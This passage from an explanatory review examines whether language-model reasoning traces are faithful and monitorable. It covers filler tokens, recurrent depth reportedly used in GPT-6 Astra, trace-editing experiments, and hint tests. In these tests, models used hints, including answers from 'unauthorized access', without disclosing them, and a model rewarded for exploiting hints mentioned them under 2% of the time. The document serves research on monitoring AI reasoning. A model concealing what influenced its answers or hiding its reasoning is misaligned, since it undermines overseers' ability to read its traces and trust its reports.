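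The two findings are compatible. Wei and colleagues gave dots to models that had never learned to use them, on word problems where one calculation usually needs the result of another. Pfau and colleagues trained models to use dots on problems that split into independent parts. Their result shows that a model can do useful computation during a stretch of text that contains no trace of it, so reading what a model wrote may not reveal what it computed.

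### The trace as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, proposed a way of thinking about traces that explains why they are useful and why they may still be opaque. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. A sensible solver would write down whatever they would need next, such as a partial result, and might use abbreviations or a private code. An observer could therefore misread a board that the solver used successfully.

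Levy and colleagues write the generation loop as a formula, with M for the model, Sₖ for the text after k runs and ⊕ for adding to the end:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The sequence S is the process's state, meaning everything the next run needs to continue. Programs cache the vectors from earlier positions to save time, but the model could recompute them from the tokens. The whiteboard analogy is a little too severe, because the solver loses their memory, while a model can still use unwritten work from earlier positions, much as Pfau and colleagues' models used what they had computed at the dots. But each layer can use only what the layers below it computed at those positions, so this work doesn't replace a written result, which enters at the first layer and is available to every layer.

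Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first comes from multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the products. The sixth is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42. A program that writes the sequence one number at a time needs every earlier number to produce the 42, but none of the multiplications appear in its output. Someone who saw only the sequence could guess the rule but couldn't be sure the program used it. Another program might write every second number and work out the missing ones internally.

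The numbers might not mean what they appear to. A program could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still report the right answer, 42. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" might similarly be a code for something else rather than a reflection on the approach.

These examples show that a trace can help a model reach an answer even if it doesn't mean to the model what it means to a reader. They don't show that language models use private codes, and there is some reason to expect models to keep ordinary meanings. A model learns from human text what usually follows "3 + 6 = 9", so using it in its normal sense takes no extra training. Reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency, since rewarding only correct answers does not reward normal usage. OpenAI's *Safety overview*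 (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company had seen no evidence of the model hiding its reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. This is evidence against that kind of code, but weaker evidence against small changes in how the model uses particular phrases.

The claim that traces are incomplete is better supported. A run of 96 layers produces a single token, so most of its computation does not appear in the trace. The trace may still contain the main intermediate results, at least when the problem is too long for the model to solve without writing them down.

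### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

How much a model has to write depends on how much computation it can do per token. A developer can increase that computation by sending the vectors through the same layers more than once, a technique called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. If a network has 40 layers and runs the middle 20 three times, each token gets 80 rounds of computation with no extra parameters. Intermediate results pass from one loop to the next as full vectors, so they don't have to be reduced to a single token, but they also leave no text to read. Pan and colleagues report a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that a transformer with enough layers can internally carry out a written process of a given length.

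In early September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the company had used this technique. The article said the technique improved the model's performance but meant that the model would reveal less of its thinking. It relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report in his response, and wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details later (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

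OpenAI's launch documents don't settle whether GPT-6 Astra is looped. The safety overview doesn't mention recurrent depth, and the training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but not the network's design. Three months later, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

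If Pachocki's figure is right, the change adds much less depth than a long trace does. Doubling the depth might let a model do in one run what used to take two, so a calculation with 1,000 written steps would need about 500. A trace of a thousand tokens multiplies the available depth by a thousand. But outsiders can't check Pachocki's figure, because OpenAI hasn't published the depth of either model.

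Astra writes less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of how much a second model could learn from the traces, OpenAI found that Astra's were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The company wrote that Astra seemed to have "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". Looping is one possible explanation. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, prefers the explanation that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and Raschka points out that nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, also attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture.

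*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a later study from OpenAI, reports that some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model both improve a model's ability to reason without a trace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is calculated by raising e to the power of the model's average penalty in pretraining. The evidence that draganover collected also links lower perplexity to a greater ability to work without written steps. Ordinary progress in pretraining would therefore shorten traces to some extent even if no company used loops.

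Neither development removes the need for written steps. A model that runs its layers a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth, so the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal described also apply to it. It can follow the pea through more swaps without writing anything down, but it will still need written steps if the sequence is long enough.

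## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model that needs written steps to solve a long problem may still solve a short one without using them. Researchers test for reliance by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. A changed answer shows that something in the altered text mattered, but an unchanged one is harder to interpret because the model may have either not used the steps or corrected the alteration.

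### Four ways to change a trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests that most later work builds on. The team sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters. The traces averaged only four sentences.

In one algebra question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. Asked what share of all Huhulians own at least four, a language model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. In one test, researchers cut off written reasoning like this after each sentence and asked the model for an answer each time. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options,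 and chose 4.67%.

The other two tests checked whether the steps help for some reason other than their apparent meaning. In one, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy barely changed, though it should have dropped if the exact wording had carried hidden information. In the other, rows of dots replaced the whole trace, and accuracy was no better than when the model answered directly.

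The table shows six of the eight benchmarks. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the trace or inserted the mistake.

| Benchmark | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with steps | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
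| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's reliance on its written steps varied widely between tasks and did not closely match how much the steps improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the steps raised accuracy by only one point but changed many answers, so they must have introduced nearly as many errors as they corrected. On HellaSwag, the model relied somewhat on its steps even though they made it less accurate.

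Newer models have complicated the result with dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* had already shown that small transformers can learn to use them. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition maths problems without writing a trace. Inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, but raised GPT-4.1's by less than a point. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Some models can therefore benefit from extra tokens regardless of their content. But Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems when it could write a trace, so extra tokens alone account for only a small part of what it gains from writing one.

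Cutting a trace also changes more than its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) covers models that must decide whether to intervene or hold back. Without a trace, the base model intervened almost every time, which made its decisions look heavily dependent on the steps. The researchers then compared neutral filler with the first half of the real trace, and the real text moved decisions back towards those made with the full trace. The content mattered, but less than removing the whole trace had suggested.

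When a model finds and corrects an inserted mistake, its answer stays the same. The mistake test counts this as a sign that the steps didn't matter, even though the model had to process them to correct the mistake. *CRoS* (2026) shows how misleading such scores can become when developers use them as training rewards. Models rewarded for changing their answers after steps were cut wrote shorter, less informative traces that often never derived the answer. Models rewarded for changing their answers after a mistake was inserted explored less and corrected themselves less.

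### Larger models and matching answers

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computation, they checked only whether each model's direct answer matched its answer after a full trace. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the answers matched more often for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the 13-billion-parameter one. On synthetic addition problems, they matched more often for larger models and for easier sums. The researchers reasoned that a model that gives the same answer either way didn't depend on the steps, and concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning.

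Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models and questioned what it measures. Answers with and without the steps can match because a weak model always picks option A or because a strong model is right both times, so a match doesn't show what the model did with its steps.

To correct for the bias, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and checked how often a model's direct answer kept the same letter. They then calculated:

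normalised rate = share of answers that match with and without steps / share of direct answers that keep their letter after shuffling

Suppose two models each give the same answer with and without the written steps 90% of the time. One is biased towards certain letters and keeps its letter 90% of the time after the answer options are shuffled, so its normalised rate is 90/90, or 1. The other is a strong model that follows the right answer to its new position and keeps its letter only 30% of the time, so its normalised rate is 90/30, or 3.

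Lanham and colleagues had found a V-shape on most benchmarks, with the smallest and largest models giving more matching answers than those in between. Bentham and colleagues found a similar shape in the Pythia models, but most of it disappeared after the correction. The smallest Pythia models' answers had seemed not to depend on the steps largely because the models were biased toward certain letters. In Llama 2, however, larger models gave more matching answers both before and after the correction.

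In a linear fit, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised rate, compared with 2.5% of the variation in the uncorrected rate. Bentham and colleagues warned that the measure may therefore reflect accuracy more than faithfulness. But some of the correlation probably comes from the correction itself. A model that answers correctly has to change letters when the options move, which makes the denominator smaller and the normalised rate higher.

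The uncorrected measure also depends on accuracy, as Lanham and colleagues' results on ARC Easy illustrate. The large model was right 96% of the time both with and without steps. Its two answers to a question can differ only if at least one is wrong, which happens on at most 8% of the questions (4% + 4%). The measure therefore couldn't have exceeded 8%, however heavily the model used its steps.

A model can give the same answer with and without written steps but calculate it differently each time. Someone who can add up a bill in her head might still pay the total she wrote on a napkin. A match suggests that the model could have reached the answer without the steps, but the model may still have used them when they were there.

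### One wrong state in a box puzzle

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoided many of these problems by using a puzzle for which a simple program can compute every correct step. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and a list of 2 to 24 swaps rearranges them. The model writes the whole arrangement after each swap, then gives the final one as its answer.

Xin replaced one arrangement in the trace with a different one and had the model continue. The replacement was wrong but valid, with each letter still appearing once. The problem itself stayed in the prompt, so a model could in principle start again from the original arrangement. Here is a short version with three swaps:

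| | Correct trace | Edited trace |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | **C B A D** |
| Swap boxes 1 and 4 | D C A B | D B A C |

The model answers D B A C if it continues from the edited arrangement, and D C A B if it ignores that arrangement and works from the problem. Any other answer means that something else went wrong.

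Xin ran 1,800 of these problems on 25 models, including eight training checkpoints from the OLMo 2 model family and a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model. The table gives results for some of the fully trained chat versions. The second column shows how often the model's own unedited trace was correct up to the point of the edit. In the last two columns, random guessing would score 4.2%, because four letters can be arranged in 24 ways.

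| Model | Correct up to the edit | Followed the edit | Direct accuracy, two swaps | Direct accuracy, four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.2% | 91.3% | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 58.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 72.5% | 27.0% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8% | 98.4% | 43.3% | 5.0% |

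In both the chat and base versions of Qwen3, the answer followed the edit 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% of the time at 14 billion. The large models almost never returned to the correct arrangement. Post-training made little difference at 4 billion parameters and above. OLMo 2 never became good enough at the puzzle to show whether longer pretraining affects how much the answer relies on the written steps.

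The results are strong evidence that the large models relied on their written steps, but they don't show that the small models ignored theirs. To count as following the edit, a model has to carry out all the remaining swaps correctly, and small models often can't. After an edit, the smallest Qwen3 chat model returned to the correct arrangement only 3% of the time. In most of the other cases it reached a third arrangement or gave no usable answer. Across all 25 models, the rate of following edits correlated at 0.99 with the rate of correct steps.

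Xin tried to separate reliance on the written steps from ability by counting only problems where the model's own trace had been correct up to the edit. With this restriction, the rate at which the smallest Qwen3 chat model followed edits rose from 18% to 44%, but larger models still followed them more often. Xin concludes that size increases reliance beyond its effect on accuracy. But this control covers only the steps before the edit, and a small model can still make mistakes afterwards. The increase with size may therefore mostly reflect a growing ability to continue from a written state.

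The two-swap problems provide a check on the matching-answers measure. Qwen3-14B failed to follow the edit on at most eight of the 1,800 problems, so it followed the edit on at least 292 of the 300 problems with two swaps. It could solve 58% of those 300 without writing anything. On the ones it could solve directly, its answers with and without steps would match, and the measure would count that as a lack of reliance on the steps, even though the model used the written state nearly every time.

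None of the capable models could answer directly at better than chance when there were four or more swaps. Xin counts a model as capable if at least half of its traces are correct up to the edit. The theory of what transformers can express doesn't rule out a fixed-depth model tracking four objects, so a larger or differently trained model might succeed.

Xin studied one kind of puzzle, using models of up to 14 billion parameters, with Qwen3's thinking mode off. The edit was also unusually hard to detect, because the replacement looked like any other arrangement. An error in a maths trace, by contrast, often contradicts the question, and Xin cites evidence that larger models recover from such errors more easily.

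### How much one step changes the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps without altering them. They took a trace up to a certain point, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. Doing this before and after a step shows how much the step changed the outcome:

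A = Q − V

V is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text before the step, and Q is the probability once the step is included. The difference, Q − V, is the step's advantage, A. DeepSeek's training method also uses a quantity called advantage, but to compare whole outputs rather than to measure the effect of a single step.

One example comes from a long trace on a competition geometry problem. The model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again, which had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and that probability rose from about 52% to 94%, giving this second check an advantage of 0.42. Out of 50 continuations, about 47 would then reach the same final answer, up from 26.

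The two sentences look equally important, but the second led the model to get the sign of a point's position wrong. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The stronger models did better than chance, but far worse than the noise in the measurements would have allowed. A reader who sees a model check its work can't easily tell whether the check changed anything.

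Most steps barely changed the probability of reaching the correct answer. In traces by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, only 1.8% of steps clearly shifted it by more than ten percentage points. The probability stayed above 50% from the first step to the last in 24% of traces with thinking off and 61% with it on. Du and colleagues say that with thinking on, more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

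That conclusion doesn't follow, because the sampled continuations contain steps too. With a trace, Qwen3-14B correctly solves 99.7% of Xin's puzzles with 24 swaps. If it were stopped after the first step and continued 50 times, nearly all of the continuations would presumably include the remaining arrangements and reach the right answer. V would be close to 100% from the start, so later steps could barely increase it, and every step would have an advantage near zero. But the model can't solve these puzzles without writing, and a single wrong arrangement almost always changes its answer.

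A high probability at the first step therefore shows that the model can reliably work out the answer, but it may not have done so yet. Du and colleagues make a related point about evaluating logical expressions. A step's advantage measures whether it did better or worse than what the model would typically have written there. A strong model might reach the right result from any point in its trace, so a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. To find out whether the answer is already available, researchers have to stop the trace and make the model answer immediately.

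### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at many points and forced an immediate answer at each. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal vectors. Lastly, they had another language model read the trace so far and report whether the trace had reached a final answer.

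The results differed between two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains difficult graduate-level science questions that often take several steps to answer. On MMLU-Redux, the forced answers and the probe often matched the final answer from the beginning, but the reader could identify it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually.

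The researchers measured how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the reader rose during a trace. A difference near zero between these rates means that the internal signal and the text developed together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text and internal signal developed at noticeably different rates even on hard questions.

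One MMLU question was about the meaning of "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to the answer the model eventually chose. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

In another trace, the model had to work out what a piece of code would print in Python 3, and the probe at first wrongly favoured an answer based on the rules of Python 2. The probe's confidence reached 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. High confidence partway through a trace therefore doesn't prove that the remaining steps have no effect.

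Boppana and colleagues use the term "performative reasoning" for cases where a model has become confident in an answer but keeps writing as if the question were open. The term suggests a deliberate show, which the measurements can't establish. The researchers attribute the behavior to training, which mostly rewards correct answers and gives a model little reason to be brief or to announce early that it has an answer.

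Phrases of doubt were linked to uncertainty about a question as a whole. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below that. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. Within a trace, however, these phrases didn't consistently come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction.

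In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied traces where the steps had clearly helped to form the answer, excluding any where the model could already answer correctly without them. They then made the model answer after each sentence. In most traces, the model's confidence rose sharply after a single sentence, and its answer stayed the same from there on. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13–23% of its tokens, and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. The choice of model affected the timing more than the difficulty of the questions did.

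The researchers then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on competition maths problems. Changing 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after that sentence. Changing half of the numbers lowered these rates to 27% and 72%.

Earlier text clearly mattered more, but the comparison isn't quite even. When the researchers changed later numbers, they kept the earlier working, but when they changed earlier numbers, they removed all the later text. The later text also mattered, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

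An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that a later check was useless. If someone adds up a column of figures a second time and gets the same total, the second addition changes nothing, but it would have mattered if the first total had been wrong. Stopping the trace early shows that the check made no difference this time, but not whether it would have caught an error.

### Easy questions and serial work

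Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often rely less on their written steps, while Xin found that they rely more. Neither result is a general rule about size, and the difference makes sense given what the models could do without steps. The large model in Lanham's study could answer 96% of the ARC Easy questions directly. Xin's larger models were much better than the smaller ones at carrying out swaps in writing, but they still couldn't do four swaps without writing out the steps.

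The same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. Boppana and colleagues compared different sizes of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux. In the full 671-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy almost immediately. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The smaller model seems to have needed its trace for questions the larger one could answer from memory.

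Hard questions don't always require many dependent steps. GPQA-Diamond is both harder than MMLU-Redux and more dependent on chains of reasoning, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Xin's puzzle separates these differences better, because only the number of swaps changes. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 58% with two swaps to chance with four or more when it answered directly, but stayed near 100% when it wrote out the steps.

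Du and colleagues' results also vary with problem difficulty. Almost all traces on the hardest competition problems contained at least one step that clearly shifted the outcome, while traces on easier maths benchmarks contained fewer such steps. This is partly because of the measure, since important steps are easiest to detect when a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If a model solves a kind of problem every time, no step can raise its chances much, even if every step is essential.

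If a model needs written steps to answer correctly, that is good evidence that it relies on them, but not needing them is weaker evidence that it doesn't. A model that performs at chance without steps and almost perfectly with them must be using them in some way, and filler experiments can then show whether the extra tokens alone would have been enough. A model that can already answer directly may ignore the steps, as DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done with the history question. It may also rely on them and make a mistake it could have avoided, as Qwen3-14B did on the two-swap puzzles.

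## Whether the steps mention what influenced the answer

Editing the steps can show that an answer depends on them, but not whether something missing from the steps also influenced it. To test for this, researchers add an influence to the question, so they know what the steps should mention.

### The hint test

Researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they take the hint to be the cause and check whether the trace mentions it. The score is:

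disclosure rate = switches to the hinted option with a trace that mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted option

Models sometimes change their answers from one run to the next anyway. With four options, a model that drops its first answer can move to the hinted option or to either of the other two. If chance switches spread evenly, the hinted option should attract about half as many as the other two combined. The corrected rate leaves these out:

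corrected rate = M / (H − O/2)

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and to one of the other two options on 10, and 14 of the 40 traces mention the hint. The uncorrected rate is 14/40, or 35%. The other two options average five switches each, so chance accounts for about five of the 40 switches to the hinted option, and the corrected rate is 14/35, or 40%.

The correction is too small when the hint gives the right answer, because a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second try without using the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a correct hint, the test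 would have counted those 16 answers as hint-driven, and the model would have seemed to conceal a hint it hadn't used. Many later studies use only wrong hints, which makes this less of a problem.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased models with suggested answers from supposed experts, or with solved examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. These biases changed the models' answers, but the steps didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as roughly holding the steps constant while varying the bias, so the bias must have changed the answer without going through the steps. That assumes the bias left the steps otherwise unchanged, which later experiments cast doubt on.

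The test leaves out questions where the answer stays the same despite the hint. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67–76% of cases, and that many models often didn't mention the hint in these cases either. But there is no evidence that the hint influenced those answers, so the models may have had no influence to mention.

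### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published hint tests of two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others suggested wrongdoing. In one, the model was told that it had "gained unauthorized access to the system", given the answer and left to decide whether to use it.

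On average across all hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For the group that included the unauthorised-access hint, Claude's rate was 41% and DeepSeek-R1's was 19%. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short traces doesn't explain the omissions. The models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

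Chen and colleagues suspected that the models hardly needed their traces to answer these questions, and that models trained to rely on their traces would disclose more. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding correct results. Disclosure at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

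In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, a medical question about what increases cancer risk came with a hint pointing to fish. The trace contains a long argument for fish but no mention of the hint.

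Other kinds of training may increase disclosure. *CRoS* proposes a reward based on scrambled traces. In one of its examples, a number puzzle, all seven models compared, including the one trained with this reward, switched from the correct answer, 1, to the hinted answer, 0. That model's trace included the words "The next number should be 0 to match the provided answer," so a reader could see why it switched.

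### Twelve open-weight models

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, with six types of hint that all pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the traces from these cases as acknowledging reliance on the hint. Young also used a two-stage check, which accepted any trace containing certain phrases about the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. This check put the acknowledgment rate at 82.6%.

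The last column of the table comes from a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026). The column gives the share of hint-following answers where words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the final reply.

| Model | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, two-stage check | Hint words in trace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
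| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 36 points higher than in Chen and colleagues' study, although the model was nominally the same. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a judge with broader criteria. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures therefore can't show whether newer models disclose more. METR had also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disclosure depended on details of how the hints were presented.

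The choice of judge mattered most for the professor hints. The two-stage check passed 97.3% of those traces, while Claude passed 53.9%. Almost all of the traces mentioned the professor, but Claude often failed them for not presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Such a trace alerts a reader to the hint but may still mislead them about how much the hint mattered.

By Claude's judgement, disclosure was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. It was highest, at 79.4%, when the hint was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. The number of parameters a model used per token explained very little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are about the same size, but their disclosure rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

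The companion study counted hint-related words in 10,506 answers that followed a wrong hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the final reply in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8% and only in the final reply in 0.5%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 replies contained any of these words. Young describes their presence in the trace but not the reply as suppression, but they may be missing because a final reply is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the trace. In either case, a user who sees only the reply doesn't see them.

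Young points out that these word counts miss paraphrases, but they could also be too high. The list for metadata hints includes "source" and the list for grading hints includes "evaluation", and both words can easily appear in a trace for reasons unrelated to the hint.

Asking a model afterwards doesn't establish whether its steps left out something that influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports tests run in December 2025 on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, including trials where the hint had no effect. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have first noticed it when asked. When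 told to check for hints, the models also reported one in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

### Leaving something out and making something up

A trace that doesn't disclose a hint may still contain only true statements. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to choose B. A trace that lists two real points in favour of B without mentioning the professor omits an influence, while one that attributes the choice to a calculation that played no part fabricates a reason. The hint test counts both as failures, though only the fabrication misleads the reader with a false reason.

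Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many omissions show only that a trace is incomplete, as any short account of a large network's computation must be. To test this, they sampled many traces for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 traces per question, Gemma 3 4B's rate approached 90%.

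That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because more samples give more chances for a mention. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 traces would do so about 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user normally sees only one trace. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should increase with more samples for every type of hint, but the small models' mentions of metadata and visual markers hardly increased. However, those mentions would also hardly increase if each trace had a very low chance of including them.

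Their judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. The researchers therefore repeated their tests of reliance using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

### Hints that work through the steps

A hint that the trace never mentions can still influence the answer by changing the steps. Zaman and Srivastava separated this route from the hint's direct influence by mixing prompts and traces. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer, q the plain question, q′ the question with the hint, t the trace written for q and t′ the trace written for q′. Then:

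direct effect = p(q′, t) − p(q, t)

indirect effect = p(q, t′) − p(q, t)

Suppose a model has a 10% probability of giving the hinted answer when it sees the question without the hint, followed by the trace it wrote for that question. If adding the hint but keeping the same trace raises the probability to 25%, the hint's direct effect is 15 points. If leaving out the hint but using the trace the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points, and much of the hint's influence comes through the steps.

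With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata that stated the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when a black square marked the right option in the examples and the hinted one in the question.

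This doesn't show how much of the trace mattered. A trace influenced by a hint may end by naming the hinted answer, and copying that last line would be enough to produce an indirect effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed this by adding the trace one sentence at a time. They chose 40 MMLU questions where a professor's wrong suggestion had clearly influenced a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They removed the suggestion from the question, added the trace's first sentence, and sampled 100 continuations. They then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

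The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had received a hint.

In these cases the answer depended on the steps, but the steps didn't include the reason they led to that answer. This is similar to the buyer who scored a flat higher for light because of the smell of baking bread. Since the researchers selected cases where the hint had influenced the answer and the trace hadn't mentioned it, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

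### Hints that take some working out

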